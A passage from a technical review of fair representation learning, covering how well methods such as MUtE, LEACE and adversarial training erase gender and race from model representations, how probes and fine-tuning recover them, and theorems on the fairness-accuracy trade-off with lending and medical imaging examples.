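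*MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) matches the groups' distributions without training an encoder. A classifier first predicts each person's group. The algorithm then rotates the data and, separately for each predicted group, transforms each coordinate so that its values follow a standard bell curve. It repeats this 70 times for the biographies. The first round roughly shifts the groups onto a common center, which makes similar people from different groups more likely to end up together, rather than good payers with defaulters. If the classifier gets someone's group wrong, the algorithm applies the other group's transformation to their data.

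The table gives results for Bias in Bios with BERT, where always guessing "male" is right 53.7% of the time.

| Method | Gender probe | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | over 99% | about 80% |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% |
| Simai and colleagues | about 56% | about 74% |
| MUtE | 53.2% | 70.2% |

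Simai and colleagues ran both Obliviator tests, and for each method reported the best of five training runs. Saillenfest used a different probe, trained for at most 20 passes through the data, so the last row is not directly comparable. On tweets, MUtE reduced a race probe's accuracy from well above chance to 50.2%, while sentiment accuracy fell from 75.8% to 71.0%.

MUtE's fairness results suggest that its gender probe missed some gender information left in the representation. After erasure, the differences between the shares of men and women assigned to each profession still added up to 0.391, down from 0.572. Someone who saw only the predicted professions could therefore guess gender with an average accuracy of about 60% over the two groups. This would be impossible if the representation were independent of gender.

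Simai and colleagues checked their own erasure more thoroughly and also found traces of the erased attribute. On the mention task, one neural network identified race 52.9% of the time, but a method that looks up the most similar examples reached 57.3%. Because the groups were the same size, the limit from McNamara and colleagues implies that 57.3% accuracy is enough for a gap of about 15 points in approval rates.

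They also tested for dependence without a probe, by shuffling the race labels many times and checking whether the HSIC for the real labels was unusually high. The test detected no dependence in any of 20 attempts with samples of 1,000 tweets, but detected some in 13 of 20 with samples of 5,000. The erasure had made race harder to find, but it could still be found with enough data.

A reader may also be able to reverse the edit. Simai and colleagues trained probes on states from a Qwen model to tell whether a prompt was toxic. The probes were right 86.8% of the time on unedited states and 71.3% after MiMiC, an edit that matches one group's averages and covariances to the other's. But MiMiC is a one-to-one map, and accuracy rose to 84.9% after the researchers reversed it. Their own method compresses the states and has no inverse, so accuracy stayed at 77.1%.

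### Changing behavior without complete erasure

An incomplete edit can still make a model's decisions fairer. Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to BERT's representations of the biographies and compared how often a classifier correctly identified a profession for the women and the men in it. The typical gap between these rates fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while profession accuracy dropped only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Refitting the classifier on the erased representations raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap again to 0.158.

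The refitted classifier had presumably learned to use traces of gender that the earlier one had not relied on. Limited erasure therefore suits a developer who controls both the edit and the model that uses the edited representation. It offers much less protection once someone else can train a new model on that representation.

Karvonen and Marks (2025) edited the directions for race and gender inside language models that were making hiring decisions, and the models then treated candidates from different groups more evenly. This setting is more favorable because the edit only has to change how the rest of that particular model, whose parameters stay fixed, uses its internal states. It does not have to hide race from every possible probe.

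## How further training and reuse bring the attribute back

The adversaries and erasers described so far each target a chosen attribute in a chosen representation. Someone who has the whole model can probe that representation, but can also read other layers, attach a new classifier to them, or continue training the model on new data. What they recover depends partly on what the model learned without anyone intending it to.

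### Attributes that nobody asked for

Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, trained small neural networks for simple tasks and then probed the last layer for other attributes. One network classified gender from photographs of faces with 90.4% accuracy. Gender and race were almost uncorrelated in the data, so the gender label was little help in guessing race. A probe still identified race with 62.18% accuracy, compared with 42.52% for always guessing the largest group. Networks trained for other tasks had also learned attributes they didn't need.

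| Task | Attribute probed | Guessing | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from a face | Race | 42.5% | 62.2% |
| Gender from a face | Which of 500 people | 1.4% | 33.7% |
| Indoor or outdoor scene | Which of 365 kinds of scene | 1.4% | 31.0% |
| Score given in a review | Which of 137 authors | 15.9% | 33.1% |
| Mortality risk from health records | Age, in nine bands | 16.0% | 32.5% |

They then trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race. Probes of these networks identified which of four races a face belonged to 60.8% to 62.0% of the time, almost as often as before. An encoder can evidently learn features that reveal race without seeing faces of several races in training, although the probe still needs labelled examples of them.

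A likely reason is that a network has to extract features such as edges, shading and the shapes of parts of the face before it can classify gender, and these features describe faces in general. Song and Shmatikov found that the lower layers of a gender classifier closely resembled those of a network trained to recognize race or identity, and that the resemblance appeared very early in training. They suspect that varied data encourages general features. With the same number of photographs, a gender classifier trained on 500 people moved further from its random starting point than one trained on 50. They also suggest that any features that reveal gender accurately may also reveal race or identity, but their experiments don't prove this.

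This also happens in larger models. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compared a general-purpose chest X-ray model with three experienced radiologists on 480 images. Nobody had trained the model to predict sex, age or race, but a linear probe of its representations predicted them more accurately than the radiologists did.

A list of forbidden attributes is therefore hard to complete. Every removal method described so far needs labelled examples of the attribute. If all the training faces are White, a training adversary that always predicts "White" makes no mistakes, so the encoder learns nothing from it. An eraser that equalizes group averages has only one average, so it has nothing to equalize. The developer could collect more varied faces, but only for attributes that someone thought to list.

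### Undoing the removal

Song and Shmatikov also tried to remove race from the gender classifier. Adversarial training and the information bound of Moyer and colleagues both reduced the probe's accuracy to about 53.3%. The researchers then attacked the cleaned representations as follows:

1. Train a separate network to predict race from labelled photographs, and record its internal features for each one.
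2. Run the same photographs through the cleaned encoder.
3. Train a small network to convert each cleaned representation into the features recorded for that photograph.
4. Train a probe for race on the converted representations.

This raised accuracy to 59.38% against the adversarially trained encoder, reversing about two thirds of the reduction. Accuracy reached only 54.31% against the information bound.

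The conversion cannot have added information about race, so the encoder must have kept some that the ordinary probe failed to use. The conversion may find more in the same data because it learns from a list of numbers for each photograph, while an ordinary probe learns from a single race label.

Song and Shmatikov's results are more mixed than their conclusion that these methods cannot suppress unintended attributes. The information bound lowered the probe's accuracy at identifying the kind of scene from 31.0% to 2.3%, close to guessing, and the conversion raised it only to 3.1%. Accuracy on the indoor-outdoor task fell by 1.6 points. Adversarial training did much worse on tweets. Accuracy at predicting the author's age group fell from 76.2% to 58.0%, while a probe's accuracy at identifying the author fell only from 38.5% to 34.3%.

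### Reusing the whole model

Someone who has the model can also remove its final classifier, attach a new one and train the result to predict the attribute. Song and Shmatikov did this with new datasets 2% to 10% the size of the original, and compared the results with networks trained from scratch on the same data. At 2%, the reused gender classifier was 4.7 points better at identifying race and 7.0 points better at recognizing individuals. A network that had learned to predict age from tweets was 13.0 points better at identifying who wrote them. These advantages mostly shrank as the new dataset grew, and on health records the reused network was slightly worse than the one trained from scratch at three of the five sizes.

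The original training data can be long gone by this time. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organizations to disclose why they collect data. Song and Shmatikov see a difficulty for such laws, because nobody can list everything a model has learned that might later serve another purpose. Relearning, in which a language model regains removed knowledge through further training, poses a similar problem.

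Most removal methods remove the attribute only from the last layer. In the earlier example with two independent measurements, x₁ and x₂, a person belongs to group A whenever x₁ is larger. A network might hold both measurements in an early layer and output only their sum. The output reveals nothing about the group, but anyone who has the network can read the early layer and compare x₁ with x₂.

Song and Shmatikov tested this on face identity by applying an adversary to each of the network's five layers in turn. With the adversary at the last layer, gender accuracy did not fall, but a network built on the third layer still recognized people up to 7.4 points better than one trained from scratch. An adversary at the first layer, at the lowest of the three strengths they tried, lowered gender accuracy by 1.7 points and reduced the advantage over training from scratch to at most 0.5 points at any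 layer. At twice that strength, gender accuracy fell by 45 points, to the level of guessing. Removing identity from early layers can therefore work, but the useful range of settings may be narrow. Even complete success would only remove the advantage of starting from this model, and someone who could collect labelled faces could still train their own network to recognize people.

### Debiasing a language model before others train it

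Many developers fine-tune a pretrained language model, training it further on a smaller dataset for their own task. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested whether reducing a bias, meaning a learned association such as that between "nurse" and "she", before fine-tuning makes the final classifier fairer. Weakening an association is a more modest goal than hiding gender altogether.

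Researchers subtracted bias directions from the embeddings of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, at up to 50 times the standard strength. This weakened the pretrained model's associations between occupations and pronouns, as intended. They then fine-tuned the model to identify people's occupations from the Bias in Bios biographies with the pronouns removed. The resulting classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognize a surgeon described as "he" as one described as "she". Across occupations, the disparities with the strongest debiasing had a correlation of 0.96 with those without debiasing.

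The fine-tuning data explained most of the disparities. Even a RoBERTa network that started from random parameters instead of pretrained ones showed a very similar pattern. Yet giving each occupation equal numbers of "he" and "she" biographies hardly reduced the disparities, presumably because the biographies still differed in other ways.

Pretraining also contributed to bias in a second task, detecting toxic comments. Toxicity classifiers often flag harmless comments for containing words such as "gay". Steed and colleagues removed every mention of such terms from the fine-tuning data. The original pattern of false alarms disappeared in a model without pretraining, but in pretrained RoBERTa the new pattern had a correlation of 0.93 with the old one, probably because the model had already learned from the web how people use these words. The bias could come from either pretraining or the fine-tuning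 data, so cleaning only one of them was not enough.

Other work has been more encouraging about debiasing in advance. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) first fine-tuned a model to reduce bias, then fine-tuned it on the final task without trying to reduce bias. Some of the reduction in bias carried over.

Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, tested newer models from the Llama, Gemma and Phi families. They trained each model to give "women" and "men" similar probabilities as answers to questions such as who often has difficulty repaying a loan. This cut the difference between the two probabilities by 85% to 93%. They then fine-tuned the models to predict employment, income and credit risk. Fairness improved in 23 of 27 comparisons, but usually only a little. On the Adult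 income data, the gap between the shares of men and women predicted to have high incomes started at 31 to 34 percentage points and fell by only 0.5 to 1.1. Fine-tuning did little to discourage the association between sex and income, since each record stated the person's sex and the labels reflected real differences in income.

Many users only write prompts for a model and never fine-tune it, so its parameters stay the same. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) measured how often four models linked "he" or "she" to each of 40 occupations, first without task instructions and then with them. The two patterns across occupations had a correlation of at least 0.94 in every model, though the size of the bias could change. In the largest Llama model, it fell from 22% to 10% with instructions. None of the debiasing prompts tested worked consistently. Debiasing the model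 itself might therefore help users who only write prompts more than those who fine-tune it, though the study measured correlations and did not test this directly.

### Protecting one vector and exporting another

A hospital that uses a language model to summarize patients' notes may keep some of the model's internal vectors for search or monitoring, under looser access rules than the notes have. *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, whose results for gender appeared earlier, mainly studied race as recorded in hospital files. It tested probes on five equal groups, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

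After ordinary fine-tuning, a linear probe identified race from the vector for the last word or word fragment 23.0% of the time. Fine-tuning with gradient reversal on that vector reduced this to 20.3%, with little loss in the quality of the summaries, but a probe of the average vector over the whole text was still right about 32% of the time. When the researchers applied a stronger adversary to the average vector instead, a probe could still identify race 30.8% of the time in the best version.

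The last vector also became less protected as training continued, even though the adversary remained active. Between steps 1,200 and 2,000, the linear probe's accuracy rose from 20.3% to 22.7%, and a neural network probe's rose from 20.6% to 22.8%. The margins of error are about 1.6 points, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Developers should still test the exact version of the model they will deploy.

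The summaries also revealed race. A classifier that read the protected model's summaries identified race correctly 29.9% of the time, and one trained on summaries written by hospital staff did about as well. Removing race from a vector therefore does little to hide it from someone who can also read the text.

### Encoding an attribute and using it

A probe can detect an attribute that the model does not use. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, trained networks to detect blond hair in celebrity photographs. In a deliberately biased training set, 4,975 of 5,000 blond people were women and 4,975 of 5,000 others were men. For one network, a probe predicted gender almost as well after training on a roughly balanced set (AUC 0.972) as after training on the biased one (0.982).

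The two networks leaked gender almost equally, but the biased one had learned to use it as a shortcut. It was right only about 21% of the time on its worst combination of hair color and gender, while the balanced network did far better. The researchers raised the 21% to 75% without retraining, by giving less weight to the parts of the image that mattered to a separate gender classifier and more to those that mattered to the balanced network. This changed what the network based its decision on, but not the layers that extracted the features.

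Leakage and shortcuts sometimes decrease together. In one chest X-ray network, balancing the training data lowered the probe's AUC for predicting sex from 0.877 to 0.758.

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) tested whether an attribute causes unfairness by varying how strongly models encoded it (*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*). They trained 125 versions of a model that detected fluid around the lungs and also had an output for age. Changing the strength and sign of the gradient from the age output made each version encode more or less about age. Among versions from which a probe could estimate age to within about nine years, performance differed by 1.6% per decade of patients' age when the training data was balanced and by 47% when it was skewed.

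In other cases, encoding the attribute does contribute to unfairness. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* argues that it leads to gaps between groups. Brown and colleagues found support for this in a model that detected enlarged hearts. Versions that encoded race more strongly were less fair between Black and White patients, and some of the fairer versions were just as accurate. By contrast, a model of skin conditions varied greatly by age in its accuracy on acne, but changing how strongly it encoded age made no systematic difference.

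In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared 24 attributes across six models and 230,697 images. They subtracted everything in a representation that an attribute could predict linearly, then retrained a linear classifier to detect each of ten findings, such as pneumonia.

| Attribute | AUC of a linear probe | Average loss of AUC on findings after removal |
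|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The loss depended much more on how closely an attribute was associated with a finding than on how easily a probe could detect it. But Kim and colleagues retrained the classifier after each removal, so a small loss shows that the retrained classifier could do without the attribute. The original classifier might still have used it. The removal was also only linear, and a neural network could still identify sex and race from what was left, with AUCs of 0.97 and 0.91. In a further test, nonlinear erasure of five attributes again caused the smallest losses for sex and race.

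The models were still more accurate for some racial groups than for others. The average gap in AUC was 0.069, and it did not narrow when the researchers removed race together with related heart conditions. They link the gap to differences in how common each finding is in each group.

Leakage is therefore a poor measure of whether a model's current decisions harm anyone. An auditor of those decisions has to compare error rates and outcomes between groups, then change the model or its data to find the cause. Leakage matters more to a developer who plans to release the representations or the model, even when the original task doesn't use the attribute.

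## What removal costs in accuracy

Even a method that hid an attribute perfectly could reduce accuracy. If repayment rates differ by race, a representation that reveals nothing about race cannot also contain a perfect forecast of repayment. In *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, Zhao and Gordon (2019) calculated a minimum number of errors that any such method must make.

### A minimum for the two groups' errors

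For any classifier that satisfies demographic parity, the error rates of the two groups provably add up to at least the difference between the groups' base rates.

Let p_A and p_B be the shares of each group who would repay, and let r be the share the lender approves, which parity makes the same in both. Let e_A and e_B be the shares of each group about whom the lender is wrong. The proof has three steps:

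1. In group A, each wrong approval pushes the approval rate above the base rate, and each wrong refusal pushes it below. The two rates can therefore differ by no more than the error rate, so e_A ≥ |p_A − r|.
2. For the same reason, e_B ≥ |p_B − r|.
3. The distance from p_A to p_B is at most the distance from p_A to r plus the distance from r to p_B. Therefore e_A + e_B ≥ |p_A − p_B|.

With base rates of 60% in group A and 30% in group B, the two groups' error rates add up to at least 30%, so at least one of them is 15% or higher. A lender with a perfect forecast can reach this minimum by approving 45% of each group. In A, it approves three quarters of the good payers and refuses the rest, who are 15% of the group. In B, it approves all the good payers, plus defaulters who make up 15% of the group.

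The division of errors changes with the approval rate. In the table, the lender forecasts perfectly and makes as few errors as each approval rate allows.

| Share approved in each group | Error in A | Error in B | Sum | Overall error if 95% of applicants are in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 0% | 30% | 28.5% |
| 45% | 15% | 15% | 30% | 15% |
| 60% | 0% | 30% | 30% | 1.5% |
| 80% | 20% | 50% | 70% | 21.5% |

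The last column shows that overall accuracy can be high even when a model makes many errors on a minority group. Suppose there are 950 applicants in A and 50 in B. A lender who approves 60% of each group makes no mistakes in A. In B it approves 15 good payers and 15 defaulters. It is wrong about 30% of B, but its overall accuracy is 98.5%. A developer who picks the model with the best overall accuracy would choose this one. If B were the large group, the same developer would approve 30% of each group and refuse half of A's good payers.

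A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), which published the paper, objected that these results were not really about representation learning and that Menon and Williamson had already quantified the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. The first objection is right about the basic theorem, because a lender who kept the race column and used separate cut-offs to equalize approval rates would face the same limit. Removing race from the representation, however, imposes parity, and therefore the limit, on everyone who uses that representation.

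### Approximate parity and the Adult data

If a classifier comes close to parity without reaching it, the limit falls by the size of the remaining gap:

e_A + e_B ≥ |p_A − p_B| − gap in approval rates.

In the example, a lender who approves 50% of A and 40% of B has a gap of 0.10, and its errors can add up to as little as 0.20. Zhao and Gordon also proved a version for representations, which subtracts the largest gap that anyone could produce using Z. McNamara and colleagues proved that this gap grows as race becomes easier to guess from Z, so a representation that leaks more about race permits fewer errors.

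Zhao and Gordon tested the trade-off on the Adult census records, where 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women had high incomes, a difference of about 19.6 percentage points. They trained a network to predict income and an adversary to predict sex from the network's last hidden layer. They varied the weight given to the adversary's loss.

| Weight on the adversary | Overall error | Sum of the two groups' errors | Parity gap |
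|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.189 |
| 0.1 | 0.159 | 0.278 | 0.190 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.028 |

Errors rose as the gap shrank, which Zhao and Gordon describe as consistent with their theory. But the theorem does not explain the size of the rise, because it sets a minimum for the total error, not for the amount that fairness adds. The ordinary network's errors already added up to 0.275, well above the 0.196 that full parity would require, so the theorem would have allowed parity without any added error.

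Raising the adversary's weight to 5 cut the gap from 18.9 points to 3.2 and lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. Raising it from 5 to 50 lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points but narrowed the gap by only 0.4, so the heavier adversary was presumably destroying features that had little to do with sex. With the heaviest adversary, the error rate was 23.6% for men and 12.4% for women, up from 19.5% and 8.0% without one.

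The difference between those two error rates barely changed. Zhao and Gordon proved that similar representations also limit this difference, but only if the outcome is predictable and the right decision for a given record is nearly the same in both groups.

### The cost of not trusting the data user

Requiring parity lowers accuracy even for a lender who may see everything. In *Costs and benefits of fair representation learning*, McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2019) asked how much more is lost by withholding information from the lender. They compared a trusted lender, who has the full records, with a lender who has only the cleaned records. Both try to strike the same balance between accuracy and fairness, and the difference between their best results is the "cost of mistrust". It is never negative, because the trusted lender could always clean the records and follow the other lender's rule.

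*Learning Provably Useful Representations, with Applications to Fairness* (McNamara, 2019) gives two small examples in which an encoder merges two equally common types of loan applicant. If 70% of one type and 90% of the other repay, a trusted lender who could tell the types apart would approve both anyway, so nothing is lost by merging them. If 30% and 50% repay, the trusted lender would approve only the second type. After the merger a lender has to treat both alike, and the resulting loss is 0.05 on a scale that combines prediction errors with unfairness. In general, the loss is zero if the encoder merges only people whom the trusted lender would have treated the same way.

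Decision-makers bear this loss of accuracy. Removal can also harm the people they judge, because an encoder can move two similar people far apart, and a lender may then treat them differently. McNamara proved a limit on this effect. Suppose a rule treats similar people similarly when it uses the original records, and the encoder moves at most 5% of records by more than some distance ε. When the lender applies the rule to the cleaned records, at most 10% of random pairs get decisions that differ by more than the original distance between the two people plus 2ε.

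The data producer bears neither cost but can estimate limits on both. A credit bureau only has to measure how far its encoder moves the records, and doesn't need to know who repaid. To estimate a limit on the cost of mistrust, it must also assume that small changes in a record mean small changes in the probabilities of repayment and of belonging to a group. On the Adult and COMPAS datasets, stronger removal distorted the records more and reduced the worst discrimination an adversary could produce. McNamara and colleagues attribute both the costs and the benefits to the same restrictions, which stop malicious users but also apply to everyone else.

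Two better-known results, from Chouldechova (2017) and Kleinberg and colleagues (2016), concern a different conflict. When base rates differ, an imperfect predictor cannot have equal error rates in both groups and also be calibrated, meaning that a given forecast is equally reliable in each group. Suppose the base rates are again 60% in A and 30% in B, and a lender wrongly refuses 20% of good payers in each group. If 80% of the people it approves repay in both groups, it must have approved 30% of the defaulters in A but only 9% of those in B. As McNamara recounts, this conflict was behind the dispute over COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. The news organization ProPublica objected that Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely to get a high-risk rating than white defendants who did not, while the company replied that such a rating was no less accurate for Black defendants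 than for white ones. The conflict arises even if the predictor uses every column, so it is not a cost of removing information. It also disappears if the predictor is perfect, whereas parity makes perfect prediction impossible whenever base rates differ.

### When the records misstate the loss

All these losses in accuracy are measured against the recorded labels, which may be wrong. Suppose 60% of people in each group would repay on the same terms, but the bank records a default after three late payments in group A and after only one in group B. Its files might then show repayment rates of 60% in A and 30% in B. A lender who approved exactly the people who would repay on the same terms would satisfy parity and make no real mistakes, yet the files would show an error rate of 30% in B. The theorem still holds for the recorded labels, but the loss it describes results from how the bank recorded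 defaults.

This reply works only if there is evidence that the labels are wrong. If B repays less often because of low wages, the history may be unjust, but parity will still lead to extra defaults, which may hurt the borrowers as well as the bank.

Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, make a related argument that is easy to mistake for this one. They assume the labels are correct and the other columns are less informative about the disadvantaged group. They also use a different criterion, equal opportunity, which requires only that the lender or employer wrongly reject the same share of suitable people in each group.

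In their example, employers see exam scores that follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. In the advantaged group, suitable candidates average 4 and unsuitable ones 0. In the disadvantaged group, the averages are 4 and 1, so the scores separate the candidates less well. If half of each group is suitable, the most accurate cut-offs are 2 for the advantaged group and 2.5 for the disadvantaged group. With these cut-offs, employers wrongly reject 2.3% of suitable candidates in the advantaged group and 6.7% in the disadvantaged group.

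Lowering the second cut-off to 2 equalizes these rates. But it also admits 16% of the unsuitable candidates in the disadvantaged group, and the error rate there rises from 6.7% to 9.1%. On ideal data, where that group's unsuitable candidates also average 0, a cut-off of 2 is the most accurate choice, with an error rate of 2.3%.

Dutta and colleagues proved that such ideal data always exist in their model, and concluded that accuracy on biased data is a problematic measure. The proof does not show that the ideal data describe real people, and several ideal datasets can fit the same rule. An employer still has to choose among the people who apply, using the scores they have.

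Their more practical suggestion is to collect better information. A new column helps exactly when it adds information about suitability that the existing columns lack. If a second, independent test separates the average scores of suitable and unsuitable candidates in the disadvantaged group by just 1 point, the lowest possible error rate for that group falls from 6.7% to 5.7%. This is the opposite of removal, because the employer learns more about each candidate.

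### When the population changes

Removal can also improve accuracy later, if the link between the attribute and the label disappears. Suppose a lender knows only whether each applicant belongs to group A or group B. The groups are the same size, and 60% of A and 30% of B would repay. Approving A and refusing B is right 65% of the time. Without the group, the lender does best to refuse everyone, which is right 55% of the time. If A's repayment rate then falls to 30%, the group-based rule is right 50% of the time and refusing everyone is right 70% of the time. But if B's rate rises to 60% instead, the group-based rule is right 50% of the time and refusing everyone only 40%. Hiding the group keeps the lender from relying on a difference that no longer exists, but the lender still doesn't know the new repayment rate.

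Medical imaging offers a realistic test because hospitals often use models trained elsewhere. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, using six training methods. It tested them on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam, in 42 combinations of collection, diagnosis and attribute. For most diagnoses, it measured fairness by the difference between groups in the share of sick patients a model missed.

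On the Boston X-rays, the rate at which ordinary models missed enlarged hearts differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Several methods, including gradient reversal, closed this gap while keeping a similar AUC. This is consistent with Zhao and Gordon's limit, because equal rates of missed diagnoses do not require equal rates of diagnosis. But among models that judged whether an X-ray was free of disease, the fairer ones tended to have lower precision. They also tended to have larger differences in calibration between groups, as one would expect from Kleinberg's result.

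Fairness in Boston predicted fairness elsewhere poorly. In five of 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair on the other collections. Choosing the models whose representations revealed least about the attribute worked better than choosing those with the smallest gap in Boston. Of the six methods, gradient reversal gave the smallest average gap on new data. The researchers first discarded models whose AUC in Boston was too far below that of the best ordinary model. Their results therefore support removal as a way to keep gaps small at a new hospital, but do not show that removal makes diagnoses there more accurate.

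In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) tested how adversarial removal affects accuracy on X-rays, skin photographs and images of the retina. They did 660 training runs across eleven combinations of dataset and attribute. When the test images came from the same population as the training images, removal never noticeably improved accuracy for either group and often reduced it.

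They then damaged the training data for one group in three ways and tested on undamaged data:

- When they altered the group's images, so that disease looked different in that group, removal improved its accuracy, provided the attribute was easy to detect in the images.
- When they dropped some of the group's records, so that disease became more or less common in it, removal gave little benefit.
- When they changed some of the group's labels, removal again gave little benefit.

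When labels are biased, the measured loss of accuracy from removing an attribute may be meaningless, but removing the attribute does not correct the labels.

Removal did the most harm where the attribute was hard to detect, and there it lowered accuracy for both groups. Jones and colleagues suggest that the features that reveal such an attribute may be entangled with those that reveal disease. They also point out that better evidence is scarce because a proper test needs biased training data and unbiased test data, and anyone who had unbiased data could train on them instead. The damage they did to the records was artificial, and real biases are probably messier.

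### Comparing people with the same label

Some of the accuracy is lost because Z must have the same distribution in both groups overall. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) instead matches the groups separately among people with each label. One adversary tries to tell group A's good payers from group B's, and another does the same for defaulters. If neither does better than chance, every classifier built on Z satisfies equalized odds.

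A perfect forecast passes this test because it treats all good payers alike and all defaulters alike. With base rates of 60% and 30%, it marks 60% of A and 30% of B as "high". This gap of 0.30 cancels the difference in base rates, so the minimum for the errors drops to zero. The lender avoids the loss of accuracy by giving up parity, and Z again carries some information about race.

A minimum of zero doesn't mean that errors will be low, since the lender still has to predict well. Under equalized odds, the difference between the groups' error rates is exactly

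|p_A − p_B| × |false positive rate − false negative rate|.

If the lender wrongly approves 20% of defaulters and wrongly refuses 10% of good payers, the error rates are 14% in A and 17% in B, a difference of 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. Zhao and colleagues therefore weight errors on each label equally when they train the classifier, however rare the label is, which keeps the error rates on both labels down.

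On COMPAS, where 40.0% of white and 52.9% of Black defendants reoffended, every removal method tested lost some accuracy, but the paper's own method lost the least. On Adult, it was the only method that nearly eliminated the difference between men's and women's error rates, which was about 12 points with the others, but it made considerably more errors overall. The method gives people with high incomes half the weight, though they are only a quarter of the people in Adult, and this makes the classifier less accurate about the rest.

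Matching within labels also requires the data producer to know the labels, so a credit bureau that doesn't know who repaid can't do it. Even when the labels are known, a representation matched for one task may not be fair for another.

### When removal costs nothing

Zhao and Gordon's minimum is zero when base rates are equal, but the accuracy actually lost depends on what a lender could have predicted. If 40% of A and 30% of B repay and no column helps predict who will, the most accurate lender refuses everyone in both groups. That lender already satisfies parity, so requiring it doesn't reduce accuracy even though the base rates differ.

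Removal can preserve all the information about repayment only if the best forecast from the full record has the same distribution in both groups. Otherwise, any Z that preserved the forecast would also reveal something about the group. When the distributions match, the encoder can release the forecast itself as Z. The groups' base rates must then also be equal, because a group's base rate is the average of its forecasts.

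Whether a developer can achieve this may depend on the encoder's inputs. Suppose half of each group rents. In group A, all the renters repay and all the owners default, while in group B the reverse is true. An encoder given both group and housing status can release a perfect forecast that is "high" for half of each group, so hiding the group doesn't reduce accuracy. An encoder given only housing status has nothing useful to release, and the lender's accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

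Jones and colleagues argue that removing an attribute usually either changes nothing or reduces accuracy. They divide a record into features that the outcome causes, such as the appearance of a skin lesion, and features that the attribute causes, such as skin color. If the second kind adds nothing to the prediction once the first is known, an ordinary model won't use it, so there is nothing to remove. If it does add something, removing it reduces accuracy as long as the population stays the same.

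Their proof assumes that a fair representation does not use features tied to the attribute, but the encoder in the renting example does use them. It also assumes that an ordinary model keeps only what helps with its task. Song and Shmatikov's gender classifiers also encoded race, and removing such extra information need not reduce accuracy.

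## Why no fixed representation is fair for every task and population

The clean code has a parity gap of zero because it marks 350 of the 500 people in each group "high". That result depends on those 1,000 borrowers as well as on the encoder. If the lender uses the same encoder at another branch, different people will apply, and the two shares may no longer be equal. Lechner and colleagues proved in 2021 that every useful representation has this weakness, and Lechner and Ben-David revised the proofs in 2022.

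### The same encoder at another branch

Both papers mainly consider the malicious user, who may choose any decision rule, so every possible rule must be fair. They define a representation's adversarial unfairness as the largest gap that any rule can produce in a given population. When Z has only two values, this is the difference between the share of one group marked "high" and the share of the other.

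| Branch | "High" in group A | "High" in group B | Largest parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 350 of 500 | 350 of 500 | 0 points |
| Second | 56 of 80 | 28 of 40 | 0 points |
| Third | 72 of 80 | 16 of 40 | 50 points |
| Worst case | 80 of 80 | 0 of 40 | 100 points |

At the second branch, twice as many people apply from A as from B, and parity still holds. Lechner and colleagues illustrate their result with a branch that has 80 applicants from one group and 37 from the other, and treat that ratio as the important factor. This is slightly misleading, because group sizes alone don't change the gap. It changes when the mix of applicants within a group changes. For example, the third branch might be near an office full of well-paid members of A, while its applicants from B are mostly students.

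Any rule that doesn't give everyone the same decision has a worst case. If the rule treats everyone in A alike, say by approving them, then anyone it refuses must be in B. If it approves some members of A and refuses others, then every member of B gets the opposite decision from someone in A. Either way, someone in A and someone in B get opposite decisions, and in a population of people like these two the gap is 100 points. Only a representation that is identical for everyone is safe in every population, and nobody can predict anything from it.

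Random noise weakens this argument but doesn't refute it. If the encoder marks one kind of person in A "high" with probability 0.8 and one kind in B "high" with probability 0.3, a branch that attracts only those two kinds has a gap of 50 percentage points.

Equalized odds is just as fragile, even if the facts about who repays stay the same. The clean code marks 50 of A's good payers "low" and all of B's good payers "high". At a branch where A's only good payers resemble those 50, a lender who approves people marked "high" refuses every good payer in A but none in B.

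These are worst cases, and Lechner and Ben-David concede that real applicants are unlikely to be so badly selected. They still expect almost any change in who applies to affect fairness, but a small change can do only limited damage. In *Fair Normalizing Flows*, Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021) proved a theorem about errors in estimating a population, which applies equally when the population itself changes. Replacing at most 5% of the applicants in each group with different people increases the largest possible gap by at most 10 points.

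### Two tasks on one population

Now suppose the population is fixed and known, but a lender and an employer both use the representation. In group A, 60% of people would repay a loan, compared with 30% in group B. Half of each group would do well in a certain job, and within each group, job performance is independent of loan repayment.

To serve the lender and the employer perfectly, Z has to contain both forecasts. A malicious employer can then hire exactly the people who are likely to repay a loan. The employer would hire 60% of group A's suitable candidates and 30% of group B's, which violates equalized odds by 30 percentage points. The loan forecast is a proxy for race, and the data producer cannot withhold it from the employer without also withholding it from the lender.

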